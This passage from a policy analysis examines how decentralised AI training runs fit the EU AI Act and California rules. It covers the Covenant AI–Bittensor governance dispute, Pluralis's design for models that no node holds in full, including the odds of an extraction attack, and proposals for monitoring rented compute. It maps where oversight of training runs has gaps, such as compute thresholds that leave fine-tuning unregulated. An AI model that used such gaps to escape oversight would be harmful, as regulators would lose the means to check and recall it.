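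By this reading, Covenant AI would probably be the provider of Covenant-72B if the model is available in the EU. The companies behind today's open runs choose the model and data, supply the training software and publish the result under their own names. If a run had no coordinator, the provider would be harder to identify. The group as a whole might then be responsible, but a loose collection of node operators may not be a legal entity or have an office or bank account.

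According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must do the following.

- Keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- Follow a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training data.
- Appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

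If the provider publishes the model's parameters under a free and open-source licence and does not charge for the model, only the copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so an open run above 10²⁵ floating-point operations would have the full set of duties.

If a developer combines separately trained models by averaging their parameters, the Commission counts the operations used to train all of them. If ten groups each used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a copy, the total would be 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for systemic risk.

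The rules are looser for groups that continue training somebody else's model. They generally become providers only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For example, a company would need about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model with 32 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. A group of volunteers could then use up to 6.4 × 10²³ operations to modify it, more than Covenant-72B's entire training took, without becoming its provider under this criterion. The Commission wanted to spare ordinary fine-tuning from regulation and acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. But Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so compute is a poor measure of a modification's effect.

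Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that do not comply with the AI Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act but left the duties for these models on schedule. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, including inspections and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations. Penalties based on turnover would have little effect on a group of volunteers with no income.

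California's strictest duties have a similar limit, because they apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The best-known startups in decentralised training had raised only about $145 million between them by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues.

### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

A run that anyone can join may still depend on only a few people. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, where it had trained Covenant-72B. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, of imposing changes to the network without consulting anyone. Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves such changes.

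Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant AI. According to Dare, Steeves suspended token payments to the company's subnets (the parts of Bittensor that it ran), removed its right to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrew its infrastructure from use, and timed large token sales to put pressure on the company.

Steeves denied this the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Steeves claimed to have no power to suspend payments, and to have sold some tokens because Covenant AI's subnets were not running. Such sales reduce a subnet's payments, but any token holder can make them, and Steeves's sales came to less than 1% of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts, saying that Dare was removing honest criticism, and claimed not to know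 what the accusation about infrastructure meant. Steeves did not respond to the claim about control of the three-person group.

Nobody had independently confirmed Dare's accusations when BTC-ECHO covered the dispute that month. But Bittensor's own documentation supports part of the complaint. According to its *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control software upgrades and other privileged operations, and participants have no vote on the blockchain. The documentation does not show whether Steeves controls those keys.

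Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a wider system that was still in development in mid-2026. The three key holders would vote first, and then a review group of up to 32 prominent subnet owners and token holders would vote. A proposal would take effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers voted against it. The review group would add no check on the three key holders until it has members.

This concentration makes oversight easier for a government, because three key holders are easier to find than hundreds of node operators. Pluralis-8B likewise depended on Pluralis' own machines, so the company could have stopped the run. For participants, the concentration is a problem, since they may contribute hardware to a network whose rules a few people can change. An authority that relied on those few people would also have to act before the organisers publish the model, because changing the network's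 software does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

### A model that nobody holds in full

Some developers want to prevent participants from ever having a complete copy of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at Pluralis, 2026) proposes a design for this, for a commercial reason. If node operators could copy the finished model, they could use it without paying, and the network would have no income to share among those who trained it.

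Even if each node holds only one pipeline stage, an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage. The design therefore keeps changing the stages so that copies from different times do not fit together. Suppose stage 1 multiplies its input by 3 and stage 2 multiplies the result by 4. At each change, stage 1 multiplies its parameter by a random number and stage 2 divides its own by the same number, so together they still multiply the input by 12.

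| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| After a change by 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| After a further change by 5 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |

The complete model always multiplies by 12. But somebody who copied stage 1 after the first change and stage 2 after the second would have 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. In a real model, the random number is a large matrix $T$. If $V$ holds the last weights of one stage and $U$ the first weights of the next, then

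$$V \rightarrow VT, \qquad U \rightarrow T^{-1}U$$

and the product $VU$ stays the same. Both stages delete $T$ afterwards.

Long and colleagues tested this on two small language models, with 0.5 billion and about 1 billion parameters. Ten thousand changes raised perplexity by less than 0.01. With a change every 30 seconds, the finished model took 3% longer to respond, and training took 1.6% longer. Training mismatched stages further until they worked together took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch.

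The protection depends on how the organiser arranges the nodes. If an attacker controls a share $p$ of the nodes, and each of $S$ stages has $R$ replicas, the approximate chance of collecting a matching set over $T$ changes is

$$(T-2)\,(3pR)^S$$

where $T$ is now a number and not a matrix. Suppose an attacker controls one node in 1,000 and keeps rejoining for 100,000 changes, or about five weeks. With 10 stages of 50 replicas each, the chance of success is about 0.06%. With 5 stages of 100 replicas each, the formula gives a value far above 1, which means that the attacker would almost certainly succeed. A network therefore needs many stages and few replicas of each, although fewer replicas also make it easier to lose a stage by accident.

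Nobody can recall a published model once people have copies, but an unextractable model works only while the nodes holding its stages run it together. Stopping every replica of one stage would therefore disable it everywhere. To do that, an authority would have to reach either the operators of those replicas, who might be in several countries, or a coordinator able to exclude them. A recall would also have to cover backups, because operators who had saved their stages at the same moment could put the model back together.

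Auditors could still test such a model's behaviour by sending it questions, because the changes to its parameters do not affect its answers. To examine its internal workings, they would need the operators of all the stages to cooperate at the same time. They also could not use a hash of the parameters to check that the model in use is the one they tested, because the hash would change every 30 seconds.

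Accountability would be stricter in one respect, because an unextractable model would not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption. The exemption requires public parameters and free access, while an unextractable model is meant to keep its parameters private and charge for access. Its provider would therefore owe the authorities full documentation of a model that the provider itself might never hold.

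### Proposals for oversight

Kryś and colleagues recommend that cloud providers identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, monitor the general pattern of their work, and share enough information to recognise a single training run spread over several companies. Mechanisms built into chips could also help, but Kryś and colleagues call research on them preliminary and say it is not advancing fast enough.

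These checks could cover much of the hardware in a large open run. Each node in the Covenant-72B run needed eight B200 GPUs, which few people have at home, so many operators probably rent such machines from companies that could identify them. The checks would miss a run on thousands of privately owned computers, although it would be hard to gather enough computing power that way to matter.

Export controls also remain useful, because infrequent synchronisation reduces the need for fast networks but not for chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments pay more attention to each node's internal networking equipment and memory speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions proposals to limit distributed training by restricting networking. Restrictions on links between sites would probably achieve less as training methods come to need less communication.

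Governments also lack a good forecast of how much computing power an open run could attract. Kryś and colleagues call for a precise estimate that includes consumer GPUs and small data centres. Epoch AI's later range of 50 to 5,000 times is too wide to provide one. At the lower end, the largest internet runs would only just pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk, while at the upper end they would far exceed California's threshold.

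Any new rules would also affect the benefits of decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues expect it to give developers access to private data that owners will not hand over, let countries cooperate without sending data abroad, and reduce the power of a few large companies. They also support research on how society can withstand the spread of powerful models, which does not depend on finding every training run.
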